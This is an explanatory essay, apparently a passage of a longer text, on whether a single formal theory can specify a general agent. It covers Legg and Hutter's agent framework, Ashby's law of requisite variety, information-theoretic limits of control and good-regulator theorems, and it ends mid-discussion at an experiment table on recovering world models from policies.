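# Whether a single formal theory can specify a general agent for complex environments

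## What would it mean for one formal theory to specify a general agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is everything that responds to those actions and produces the observations. A general agent can pursue goals in many different environments, including some its designers never foresaw. Some researchers expect a single compact mathematical theory to define how such an agent behaves. Others think general agents will need many models, methods and theories. The two sides disagree partly because they use the same words in different senses.

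### Agents, policies and rewards

A thermostat is one of the simplest agents. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, a section of their AI textbook, describe one with two internal states, off and heating, in a room that can be cold, comfortable or hot. The thermostat heats when the room is cold, switches off when the room is hot, and stays in its current state when the room is comfortable. A rule like this, which maps what an agent has observed to what it does next, is a policy. Even a thermostat's policy depends on past readings as well as the current temperature, because in a comfortable room the heater is on if the last uncomfortable reading was cold and off if it was hot.

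Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the general form. Write o for an observation, a for an action and r for a reward, which is a number that signals how good the agent's current situation is. The agent is then a function π that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything so far:

π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ)

The environment is a matching function μ, which gives the probability of the next observation and reward:

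μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, which would suit a thermostat, a cold reading brings a reward of 0.0, a warm one 1.0 and a hot one 0.3. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but whoever sets up the environment decides what earns reward, so the same agent can face any number of tasks. They stress that the framework covers only the roles of agent and environment and leaves their inner workings open. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and treats agent and policy as the same thing.

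The inner workings matter once somebody wants to build something more complex than a thermostat. A household robot that delivers coffee and cleans rooms, like Poole and Mackworth's running example, has to plan its day and also choose the motor commands for its wheels. The thermostat's designer could list all six combinations of internal state and room state, but thirty true-or-false facts about a house give over a billion states. Engineers therefore fix an architecture, meaning the robot's permanent parts and their connections (cameras, memory, the layout of any neural networks, the rule for learning), and let the robot learn the rest from experience, such as how slippery a floor is given how shiny it looks, or where each person tends to be in the afternoon. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, makes the same distinction by comparing a theory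 of learning with a language model's architecture and training algorithm rather than with the finished model.

Some of what the robot learns may amount to a world model, a representation used to predict how the environment will respond to actions. For example, the robot could use it to predict that the glass will hit the floor if the gripper opens now. The thermostat has no such representation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) classes it as reactive, with a model only implicit in its design. The thermostat can work without its own world model because its designer knew that heaters warm rooms.

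A learning agent also needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Suppose the robot starts out 20% confident that the kitchen floor is slippery, and its wheels slip on 50% of turns on a slippery floor but only 5% on a dry one. After one slip, its confidence should rise to about 71%. If it had started at 1%, the same slip should raise its confidence to only about 9%. Two robots with these different priors would therefore have good reason to drive differently, even with the same evidence.

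*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "agent" for systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would behave as before if somebody altered the heater. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, since designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different device. A system in the middle of training is also an agent, but the frozen policy that training produces generally is not.

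*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody can settle such cases without making some arbitrary choices about where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to treat as causes, which goals to count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour to count as adaptation. On a lenient enough reading, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to later work. The choice of boundary also matters in practice, because the paper cites a result by Jiang that an agent's optimal policy can depend on where the boundary is drawn. Any theory of the best policy is therefore a theory for a given boundary. The broad definition, which includes the thermostat, is harmless as long as the boundary is explicit.

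### What "general", "complex" and "formal" add

Legg and Hutter equate intelligence with the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and "general" refers to that range. They illustrate this by comparing Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

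Here, "complex" means that the robot's situation is harder than the thermostat's in several ways. The comparison below loosely follows the dimensions Poole and Mackworth use to classify agents.

| | Thermostat | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Keep one room comfortable | Deliver coffee, clean rooms, respond to requests |
| Observation | One reading, which is all the rule needs | Partial: a view down a corridor does not show who is behind the doors |
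| Change over time | Same rule, same heater | New rooms, and people whose habits shift |
| Other agents | None that the rule takes into account | People who ask for things and walk into its path |
| Planning | None | From keeping its balance, without end, to scheduling a few hours |
| Time to compute | Never a problem | Must often act before it has found the best action |

A complex environment is not necessarily a hard one. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment in which actions and observations are related in many complex ways, and the reward is always at its maximum whatever the agent does. This environment would be very difficult to predict, but every policy would be optimal, including one that does nothing. On their account, a problem is hard when even its simplest good solution is complex.

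A theory is formal when its terms are exact enough for its consequences to follow by proof or calculation. For a theory of general agents this is a demanding standard, and the reason shows up as soon as one writes the problem down. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it in a sentence: given any class of environments, choose a policy that maximises expected reward in whichever member of the class the agent meets. Read literally, that can be impossible. Take two environments that look identical at the start. In one, the left door leads to a lifetime of reward and the right door to nothing; in the other, it is the reverse, and no one can go back. No single policy is best in both. The theory needs some way to weigh environments against each other, and a prior is the usual candidate. (AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formally defined agent, which no computer can run exactly, is the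 best-known attempt to weigh all computable environments at once.)

A theory that specifies an ideal agent must also specify how much later reward counts, because which agent is better depends on it. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a reward of 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 on every step. After 100 steps, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the explorer is ahead by roughly 936 to 900.

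An exact theory can also be arbitrary. The essay *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* asks whether a theory's results still hold when the details of its definitions change. The Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, does very well on this test, since changing the number of symbols on its tape doesn't change which functions it can compute. A formal definition of the ideal agent would be of little use as a guide if every such adjustment changed its answer.

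### Three claims that can come apart

When people say that one theory can account for general agents, they may be making any of three claims. The specification claim is that one formal theory can state what an ideal general agent does. The construction claim is that engineers can build one formally defined design that will work in complex environments. The explanation claim is that one theory can explain and predict the general agents that exist, whether people, animals or machines.

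The rules of chess define perfect play exactly, but the definition doesn't give a practical way to build a perfect player. It works backwards from the end of the game. A position is lost if the side to move is in checkmate. It is won if at least one legal move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every legal move leaves the opponent in a won one. Everything else is a draw, given rules that also end games that go on repeating. Once every position is labelled, a perfect player picks a move that leaves the opponent with the worst available label. Nobody can compute these labels from the opening position. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, however much computing power one adds. Progress has come from searching more cleverly, with heuristics and learned estimates of how good a position is. Strong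 chess programs were built this way, not by carrying out the definition of perfect play.

The definition also doesn't explain how a given player plays. A program that looks four moves ahead might take a pawn and lose its queen on move six as a result. Someone who knows how far ahead the program looks could predict the blunder without knowing what perfect play would be in that position. The labels would show only that the move was a mistake. A commenter on MacDermott's essay *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* observes that someone who doesn't even know the rules of chess could try to summarise how some algorithm plays it.

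The chess analogy makes the specification claim look stronger in one respect, because a chess player gets the rules, sees the whole board and has one goal. A general agent may have to learn the rules from partial evidence as it acts, and someone has to choose its prior, its reward and how it weighs rewards over time before "perfect" has a definite meaning. Nobody disputes that a specification exists for chess, but whether one exists for general agents is contested.

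Wentworth draws a similar distinction in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* between theories for designing agents and theories for describing them, and notes that they need different kinds of proof. A designer needs to show that some design has the desired properties, and can ignore agents that lack them. Someone describing existing agents needs results that hold for every system of a given type, but can accept weaker properties if they are realistic. Wentworth considers logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements with finite resources, a major step for design but little help with description, since bacteria and cats probably do not contain logical inductors. MacDermott calls the two branches normative and descriptive.

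Both writers treat specification and construction together, but it seems better to separate them. Genewein and colleagues, who treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, concede that practical algorithms remain elusive. They compare the situation to thermodynamics, which does not by itself provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. A narrower theory can be more useful to an engineer. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* argues that Markov decision processes, a formalism in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, are less elegant and much more limited than AIXI but have probably been far more useful in practice, because the simplifying assumption holds exactly for many interesting tasks and makes workable algorithms possible. The same essay also points out that a concise theory of intelligence may exist whether or not the human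 brain uses it.

### What "several models" can mean

The opposing view, that general agents need several models, is just as ambiguous. It can mean that a single agent needs several models internally. The household robot might keep its balance with a module that distinguishes only a few states, and decide whom to serve first with another that represents people, packages and rooms. A third module could manage the robot's day using three states: busy, available and recharging. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes a delivery robot in these terms. Each module's model would be useless to the others.

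One system can also be viewed as several agents. The same textbook mentions Marvin Minsky's idea that intelligence emerges from a "society" of unintelligent agents, and Genewein and colleagues consider systems of millions of AI instances acting in parallel. Whether the robot's balance module is part of the robot or a small agent in its own right again depends on where one draws the boundary.

Or there may be several theories because the people who study agents ask different questions. Genewein and colleagues list statistical learning theory, game theory and the thermodynamics of computation as complements to AIXI, each suited to different questions. The essay *We are confused about agency* gives a similar list that includes economics and decision theory, but adds that these fields share many concepts, especially probability theory. Someone could accept that list and still hope that a single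 theory underlies them all.

None of these views implies the others. A single formula can define an agent that weighs thousands of world models against one another, so someone who believes in a single theory may well expect the agent to contain many models. Explaining a robot that runs on one large neural network, with no separate modules, might still require control theory, economics and learning theory.

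The answer affects whether designers should look for one principle and approximate it or try to make different parts work together. It also matters for safety, because it affects what anyone can establish about a general AI before it acts. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) argue in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* that if efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, people may be able to design powerful systems transparent enough to be demonstrably safe, whereas a collection of special-case solutions would probably be too complicated to prove things about or control in advance.

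## How much variety does an agent need to control its environment?

One argument for many models starts from a limit on every agent. A thermostat has two responses, heating and not heating. These are enough to keep a room comfortable, but not to also deal with smoke, a burst pipe and a visitor at the door. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby expressed this kind of limit as a mathematical law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

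In Ashby's terms, the thermostat is a regulator, a system that acts to keep outcomes within an acceptable range despite disturbances. A system's variety is the number of distinct states it can take. Variety can also be measured in bits, with n states amounting to log₂ n bits. A light switch has one bit of variety, and a dial with eight positions has three.

### Nine disturbances and three responses

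In this example, a dial has nine positions in a circle, and something knocks it into one of them. A robot sees where the dial is and turns it back by zero, one or two notches, aiming to bring it to the same final position every time. The table gives the final position for each combination of starting position and turn.

| Dial starts at | Turn back 0 | Turn back 1 | Turn back 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
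| 1 | **1** | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |

If the robot picks the outcomes in bold, the dial always ends up at 1, 4 or 7. No policy can do better, because no column contains the same number twice. Each final position appears only three times in the table, once for each response, so it can take care of only three of the nine starting positions. The variety that remains, in bits, is

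log₂ 9 − log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58

In general, the variety of the outcomes, in bits, is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* uses the slogan "only variety can destroy variety". To hold the dial at a single position, the robot would need nine responses.

The law depends on a condition, which is that for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Turning the dial back one notch from two different positions always gives two different results. A reset button that sent the dial to 1 from anywhere would break the condition, and then one response would be enough. Passive protection also helps, as when thick walls keep a gust of wind from cooling the thermostat's room. Principia Cybernetica Web includes this as a buffering term K:

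V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E), V(D) and V(R) are the varieties of the outcomes, the disturbances and the regulator's responses. An agent also needs less variety if its goal is undemanding. If outcomes 1, 4 and 7 are all acceptable, three responses are enough. In Legg and Hutter's environment where every action earns the maximum reward, an agent needs no variety.

The law gives only a minimum, and having enough responses doesn't guarantee having the right ones. If the robot could turn the dial back by zero, one or three notches, it would still have three responses, but the dial would end up in at least four different positions.

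Ashby (1958), in *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem in information theory on how much noise a correction channel can remove. Entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, depends on how likely each state is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits because its result is easier to guess.

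Ashby's law has a short proof in these terms. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. Under Ashby's condition, anyone who knows the response can work out the disturbance from the outcome, and with a deterministic table like this one they can also work out the outcome from the disturbance. Given the response, the two are therefore equally uncertain: H(E|R) = H(D|R). Knowing the response can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(E) is at least H(E|R), and

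H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D; R)

The last term is the mutual information, the number of bits the response carries about the disturbance. It can't exceed H(R), the entropy of the responses. A robot that turned the dial at random would have plenty of variety in its responses, but it would achieve nothing because they would carry no information about the disturbance. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) quotes Ashby's own version, in which a regulator can do no more than its "capacity as a channel for variety" allows.

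### What a measurement is worth

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit that doesn't need Ashby's condition. They gave a new proof and further examples in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). They compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a hand brake, and a closed-loop controller measures the system first. Write X for the state of the system before the controller acts and C for the controller's choice of action. If ΔH is the entropy that the controller removes from the system, then

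ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open, max) + I(X; C)

So each bit of measurement buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what the best blind action could achieve.

The proof treats a controller that has just read its sensor as a blind controller facing fewer possible states. Its action can't remove more entropy from those states than the best blind action removes from the most favourable starting distribution, so ΔH(open, max) has to cover every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Averaged over the readings, the remaining entropy is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH(open, max). Not knowing the reading can't lower the entropy below this minimum, and subtracting the minimum from H(X) gives the result.

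The simplest example is a single bit, such as a lamp that is on half the time. The controller can flip the switch or leave it alone, and its goal is to have the lamp off. Without a sensor, it can't succeed more than half the time. With a perfect sensor, it always succeeds and removes one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time and removes about 0.53 bits, equal to the information the sensor supplied. An "off" button would make the sensor unnecessary, because pressing it leaves the lamp off whether it was on or off before.

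Flipping the switch satisfies Ashby's condition, but pressing the "off" button doesn't. When every available action satisfies the condition, a blind controller can't remove any entropy, and Touchette and Lloyd's inequality reduces to the entropy form of Ashby's law.

Controlling some environments requires constant measurement. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, an equation (the next x is r·x·(1 − x)) that behaves chaotically for some values of r. At r = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step on average. To keep x within an interval of a given width, a controller must repeatedly measure x about 1.5 times more finely than that width. In simulations with about 10,000 trajectories, a standard method for controlling chaos came close to this limit when its sensor's only flaw was coarse resolution, but fell well short when the sensor had random noise.

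A controller can remove entropy without achieving its goal. One that reliably turns the lamp on when people want it off removes as much entropy as one that reliably turns it off. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite to control, and say that control requires more. They left most questions about controllers with memory and learning to future work, but learning probably doesn't get around limits of this sort. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that information-theoretic limits on how well feedback can suppress disturbances hold for any stabilising controller without information from the future, including those based on deep learning.

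### Variety at the right scale

A count of total variety can also mislead, because it ignores how the parts of a system work together. Suppose four household robots each have eight possible actions. If they act independently, they have 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, or 12 bits of variety. This is ideal for four spills in four rooms, each of which needs one of eight treatments. Now suppose a heavy bookcase blocks the hall, and all four robots have to push it in the same one of eight directions. Only eight of the 4,096 combinations move the bookcase, and robots that can't communicate will rarely choose one of these. Robots wired to act in unison can move the bookcase, but they have only 3 bits of variety and can't give different spills different treatments.

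Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, develop a multi-scale law of requisite variety, under which a system has to match the variety of its environment at each scale. A surplus of small, independent responses therefore doesn't make up for a lack of coordinated ones. *Special Operations Forces* (2016), which compares such forces to an immune system, similarly concludes that Ashby's law alone can't explain how an organism regulates itself when disturbances come in many sizes.

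Scale can also reduce the variety an agent needs. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a surface that can deflect raindrops without a separate response to each. It adds that a coarse description of the environment may be enough for an agent that needs to respond only to large changes.

The multi-scale law fits well with a robot that has one module for balance and another for planning its day. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (Kant, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Stafford Beer's viable system model, a five-level scheme for organisations in which each level handles only the variety it is responsible for. But Beer's scheme is itself a single design. The law gives a reason to divide the work inside an agent, and leaves open whether one theory can specify the whole agent.

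### From the law to "no single design"

A further argument against a single design is that complex environments produce an enormous variety of disturbances, and an agent needs at least as much variety to control them. A single clean design has only a little variety, so it cannot control a complex environment.

Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, take a milder position. They divide a system into a core that stays the same and a periphery that changes, and argue that if the variety of the surroundings keeps growing, the core can't keep up and the periphery has to handle more of it. They conclude that general intelligence needs new engineering principles, because the usual method of building a system from separately specified parts suits only the core. They also mention a stronger claim, that deep learning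 lacks the variety to reach human-level intelligence.

In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015), the neuroscientist Danko Nikolić distinguishes agents by how many levels of policy they have. A T2-agent has one policy for acting on the world and a learning rule that changes it. He describes conventional reinforcement learning this way. A T3-agent has another level between these two. Slow learning shapes this middle level, which then reorganises the agent's neural network in less than a second to suit whatever the agent is looking at.

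Nikolić first estimates how much variety a human brain would have if it were a T2-agent that had stopped learning. His example is the patient H.M., who could no longer form long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation and watch a film. Nikolić counts about 10¹⁴ synapses, each able to store 4.6 bits (about 24 states), and arrives at roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states for the whole brain.

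He then estimates how much variety life demands of an agent. With a vocabulary of 15,000 words, there are about 2 × 10¹¹ three-word sentences of the form noun, verb, noun. Adding an adjective to each noun raises the total to 2 × 10¹⁸, so he concludes that a T2-brain couldn't even notice the difference between most pairs of five-word sentences. In vision, three objects from 10,000 categories give 10¹² combinations, and he puts the total at 10⁴⁸ if each object can also have 10,000 different appearances. A T3-brain does better because the varieties of its two upper levels multiply. He assigns these levels 10¹² and 10¹⁰ states, for a total of 10²², and estimates that a T2-brain would have to weigh 15 million kilograms to match this. No new algorithm or network architecture could therefore bring a T2-agent of reasonable size to human level.

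### Testing the argument

Nikolić undercounts the joint states of 10¹⁴ synapses by multiplying that number by the 24 states each synapse can take. Two dials with nine positions each have 81 joint states, not 18, and by the same rule the synapses have 24 raised to the power of 10¹⁴, a number with more than a hundred trillion digits. Thirty-five synapses would be enough for the 10⁴⁸ states he says vision requires. That requirement is itself too high, since three objects with 10,000 categories and 10,000 appearances each give (10⁸)³ = 10²⁴ combinations. The T3-agent's 10²² states fall short of both figures.

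Nikolić also describes the brain's states as stored templates, and asks how many its memory can hold for comparison with what it sees. On this more charitable reading, the limit is real, because a memory of 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits has no room for 10¹⁸ separate templates. But an agent doesn't need a separate template for every situation. There are 10²⁰ ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits each, and a few lines of code can add any pair, while a table of all the sums would be far too big for the brain Nikolić describes. Similarly, someone who knows 15,000 words and some grammar can understand a sentence without having stored it in advance. *Our Writings*, a list of research posts on the theory of agents, makes the general point that a large enough lookup table takes a longer program than computing the function directly.

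The number of states and responses a regulator needs is therefore different from the length of its description, and Ashby's law sets a minimum only for the first. The random robot showed that variety is useless unless it carries information about the disturbance, but the agent can get that information through its sensors while running, so designers don't have to supply it.

Learning widens the gap further. Cody and colleagues use deep neural networks to illustrate a core and a periphery. The rules for passing information between layers and correcting errors are largely the same in every application, and an engineer can write them down briefly. The parameters, which the network learns from data, differ between applications and may number in the billions. Kant extends the law over time, so that a system may reconfigure itself as the variety around it changes. Nikolić grants that learning increases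 variety too, since a device that can store only a million characters can hold any book of that length if it can delete one and load another.

The law implies "no single design" only if designers have to write an agent's variety into it response by response. They do for a thermostat, but generally not for a learning agent, even in an environment with no patterns. Suppose that, in the house with thirty true-or-false facts, a coin toss for each of the billion or so combinations has decided which of two responses is right. The finished policy would take about a billion bits to store, and almost certainly nobody could compress it by much. Yet the learning rule, which is to remember what worked, would take only one line. However, at one combination per second, the robot would need about 34 years to try them all once.

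A better argument for many models, based on this example, is that real environments may have so few patterns, or such different ones, that no single learning rule finds them in a reasonable time. This claim about environments and learning may be right, but Ashby's law doesn't support it. The law doesn't support the opposite view either, since it doesn't imply that there is a short learning program that can cope with every environment. Even a sound version of Nikolić's argument wouldn't settle the matter. His T3-agent is also a single design, so the argument would show only that three levels of policy are better than two.

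### Limits on action, sensing and memory

The law does limit what anyone can build. With three possible turns, a robot can't reduce the dial's possible final positions below three, however intelligent it is. A coarse sensor can impose the same limit. If the robot had all nine turns but its sensor reported only whether the dial was in positions 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, at least three final positions would still be possible. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Requisite Variety* treats this as a second interpretation of the law, in which the available information limits how much appropriate selection is possible. The same limit applies to people who supervise an AI system.

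For a general agent, sensing and memory are probably tighter limits than action, because actions combine over time. A robot that chooses one of eight motor commands every second has 8⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute, or 180 bits. Many of these sequences will have the same effect, but even a small fraction of them is a large repertoire. It is harder for the robot to sense and remember enough to know which sequence suits the situation.

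An agent needs memory whenever the right response depends on something it can no longer observe. The thermostat needs one bit of memory, for its last uncomfortable reading. Suppose one of eight people, each equally likely, asks the household robot for coffee in the morning, and the robot has to deliver it at noon without asking again. If the robot has only two memory states, it can deliver correctly to at most two of the eight people, so it will succeed at most 25% of the time.

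Kant also notes that maintaining variety makes a system less efficient, so a system should reduce its variety when it no longer needs it. A robot with finite memory can prepare for only some disturbances, and two robots of the same design will store different things if they work in different houses. What they store has to carry information about their surroundings. Whether that information must amount to a model, as Roger Conant and Ashby claimed for good regulators in 1970, is a separate question.

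## Must a general agent have a model of its environment?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) became influential, but its theorem proves much less than its title suggests. The paper claimed to have proved that a good regulator needs a model of the system it regulates, which engineers had long treated as optional. If this is right, the designer of an air traffic control system can safely begin by modelling the airport, and a brain that keeps its owner alive efficiently must learn by forming a model of its surroundings.

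### What Conant and Ashby proved

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

The robot that turns back a dial by zero, one or two notches shows why. At best, it always brings the dial to 1, 4 or 7. Suppose it sometimes turns the dial back from 2 to 1 and sometimes leaves it at 2. The outcomes would be more predictable if it always chose whichever of these two final positions is more common overall, so a robot that mixes them can't be optimal. An optimal regulator can choose at random only between responses that lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always using one of them. Its behavior is then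 a function from states to responses, which is all that Conant and Ashby mean when they call the regulator a model.

For the dial, the function carries some information, since anyone who sees the robot turn the dial back one notch knows that it was at 2, 5 or 8. But a function can also be constant. If the robot has a button that resets the dial to 1, the best policy is to press it every time without looking. The entropy of the outcomes is then zero and the robot counts as a model of the dial, although nobody could tell from its one response where the dial was. A robot with two identical reset buttons that pressed one at random would do just as well, but it wouldn't count as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist and call them unnecessarily complex.

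The theorem therefore separates consistent regulators from random ones, which has little to do with whether they contain any information about the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, complains that the paper presenting the theorem may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper Wentworth has seen. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to a related result in control theory. Thobani argues that both results define "internal model" so broadly that the term covers systems that do not use one, so neither result is evidence that an agent needs one.

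### Two repairs

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. The first, which *A generalization of the good regulator theorem* describes, lets the regulator see only part of the environment, while unobserved factors also affect the system. A simple optimal regulator's response then depends only on the probabilities that its observation gives to the system's possible states. For example, if a warm stove and a smell of coffee make it equally likely that somebody is in the kitchen, and give a robot no other useful information, the robot can respond to both in the same way. This is closer to having beliefs, but the regulator could still respond in the same way to every observation.

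The more important step is to separate learning from acting. The regulator observes its environment, stores something in memory, and only then finds out which task it has to do. Suppose the household robot looks round the house in the morning and gets its instructions at noon. If the only possible instruction is to bring coffee to whoever asked for it earlier, the robot needs to remember only one name. But suppose the possible instructions are so varied that, for any two different sets of beliefs about the house, at least one instruction requires different actions. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish those beliefs will do worse than it could have on that instruction. Because the robot doesn't know which instruction it will get, it can do as well as possible on all of them only if it stores everything its observations imply about the probable state of the house, which means it has to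 have a model.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the conclusion that every good regulator has a model, but change what "has a model" means. Their agent and environment are deterministic machines that affect each other step by step. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the two machines never leave once they start in it. The observer can then interpret the agent, in a given internal state, as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with that internal state.

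Virgo and colleagues prove that, for every good regulator, an observer can find beliefs to attribute to it that update consistently. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when a thermostat's heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24° or above, switches it on at 20° or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If it starts with the heater on in a room between 20° and 23°, or off in a room between 21° and 24°, it will be in one of these two situations at every later step. An observer can interpret the heating state as a belief that the room is between 20° and 23°, and the off state as a belief that it is between 21° and 24°. When the room reaches 24° and the heater switches off, the new belief that the room is between 21° and 24° fits the evidence but is vaguer than it could be.

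Virgo and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of this generality. The beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the thermostat, and they may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute to it only a single belief that never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Because the theorem covers both, it can't show that an agent needs anything more than a doorstop has, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always start by building a model. A theorem would have to assume more about what the agent can do to be more useful to designers.

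### Recovering a world model from a policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an agent can achieve many different goals, and concludes that any such agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This conclusion contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour can do without internal models.

In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the agent's action, and they never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent, and it always has at least two actions. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities, with a limit on its error. P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to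 a particular next state.

The simplest goals are to reach some state, or to take some action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the sequence's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the agent's failure rate, δ, is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy would, for every goal up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training, but the agent must always choose the same action for the same goal and history.

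Suppose the household robot's wheels slip on 30% of turns in the kitchen. Someone who can see only what the robot does could estimate this figure by giving it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep, then make ten turns in the kitchen and slip at most k times, or it can flash a light, then make ten turns and slip more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these. When k is 2, its best choice is to flash, because the probability of more than two slips is 62%. When k is 3, its best choice is to beep, because the probability of at most three slips is 65%. A questioner who tries every k from 0 to 10, and watches only the first action each time, would see the robot switch from flashing to beeping at 3, which suggests that it slips on about three turns in ten.

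A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Longer goals make the estimate more precise. Ten turns make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the signal and two for each turn. In general, if P̂ is the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11 at n = 50 and 0.03 at n = 500. Depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 500, its choices still determine P to within about 0.10.

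The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The recovered model could therefore assign zero probability to a fall down the stairs that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening. To reduce the permitted error to half the probability, the agent would need the same competence at goals of depth about 880. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited competence may need to learn only the more common transitions, but rare events such as falls are often the ones that matter most.

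Another weakness is that the goals in the proof are peculiar. Nobody asks a household robot to slip more than three times in ten, and a robot that was excellent at housework might be very bad at meeting such requests, in which case the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Responding to the queries is also close to stating the probability, so it is not very surprising that an agent has to know the probability to respond well. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the agent doesn't have to be good at every goal of depth n, because the proof uses only a small set, and that other sets of tasks would probably work too. If so, training on a few simple tasks could, in principle, give an agent enough knowledge for tasks it never trained on.

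The tasks do have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it must reach immediately after its first action, nobody can infer anything about P from its policy, even if the agent is optimal. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose every action in a house has the same chance of taking the robot to the kitchen. Every action is then equally good for getting there, so the same policy is optimal whether that chance is 1% or 99%.

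### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from records of random behaviour ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. The researchers then gave each agent a simpler kind of either-or goal than the one in the proof and compared the probabilities they recovered with the true ones. The table shows some of their results as average errors.

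| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

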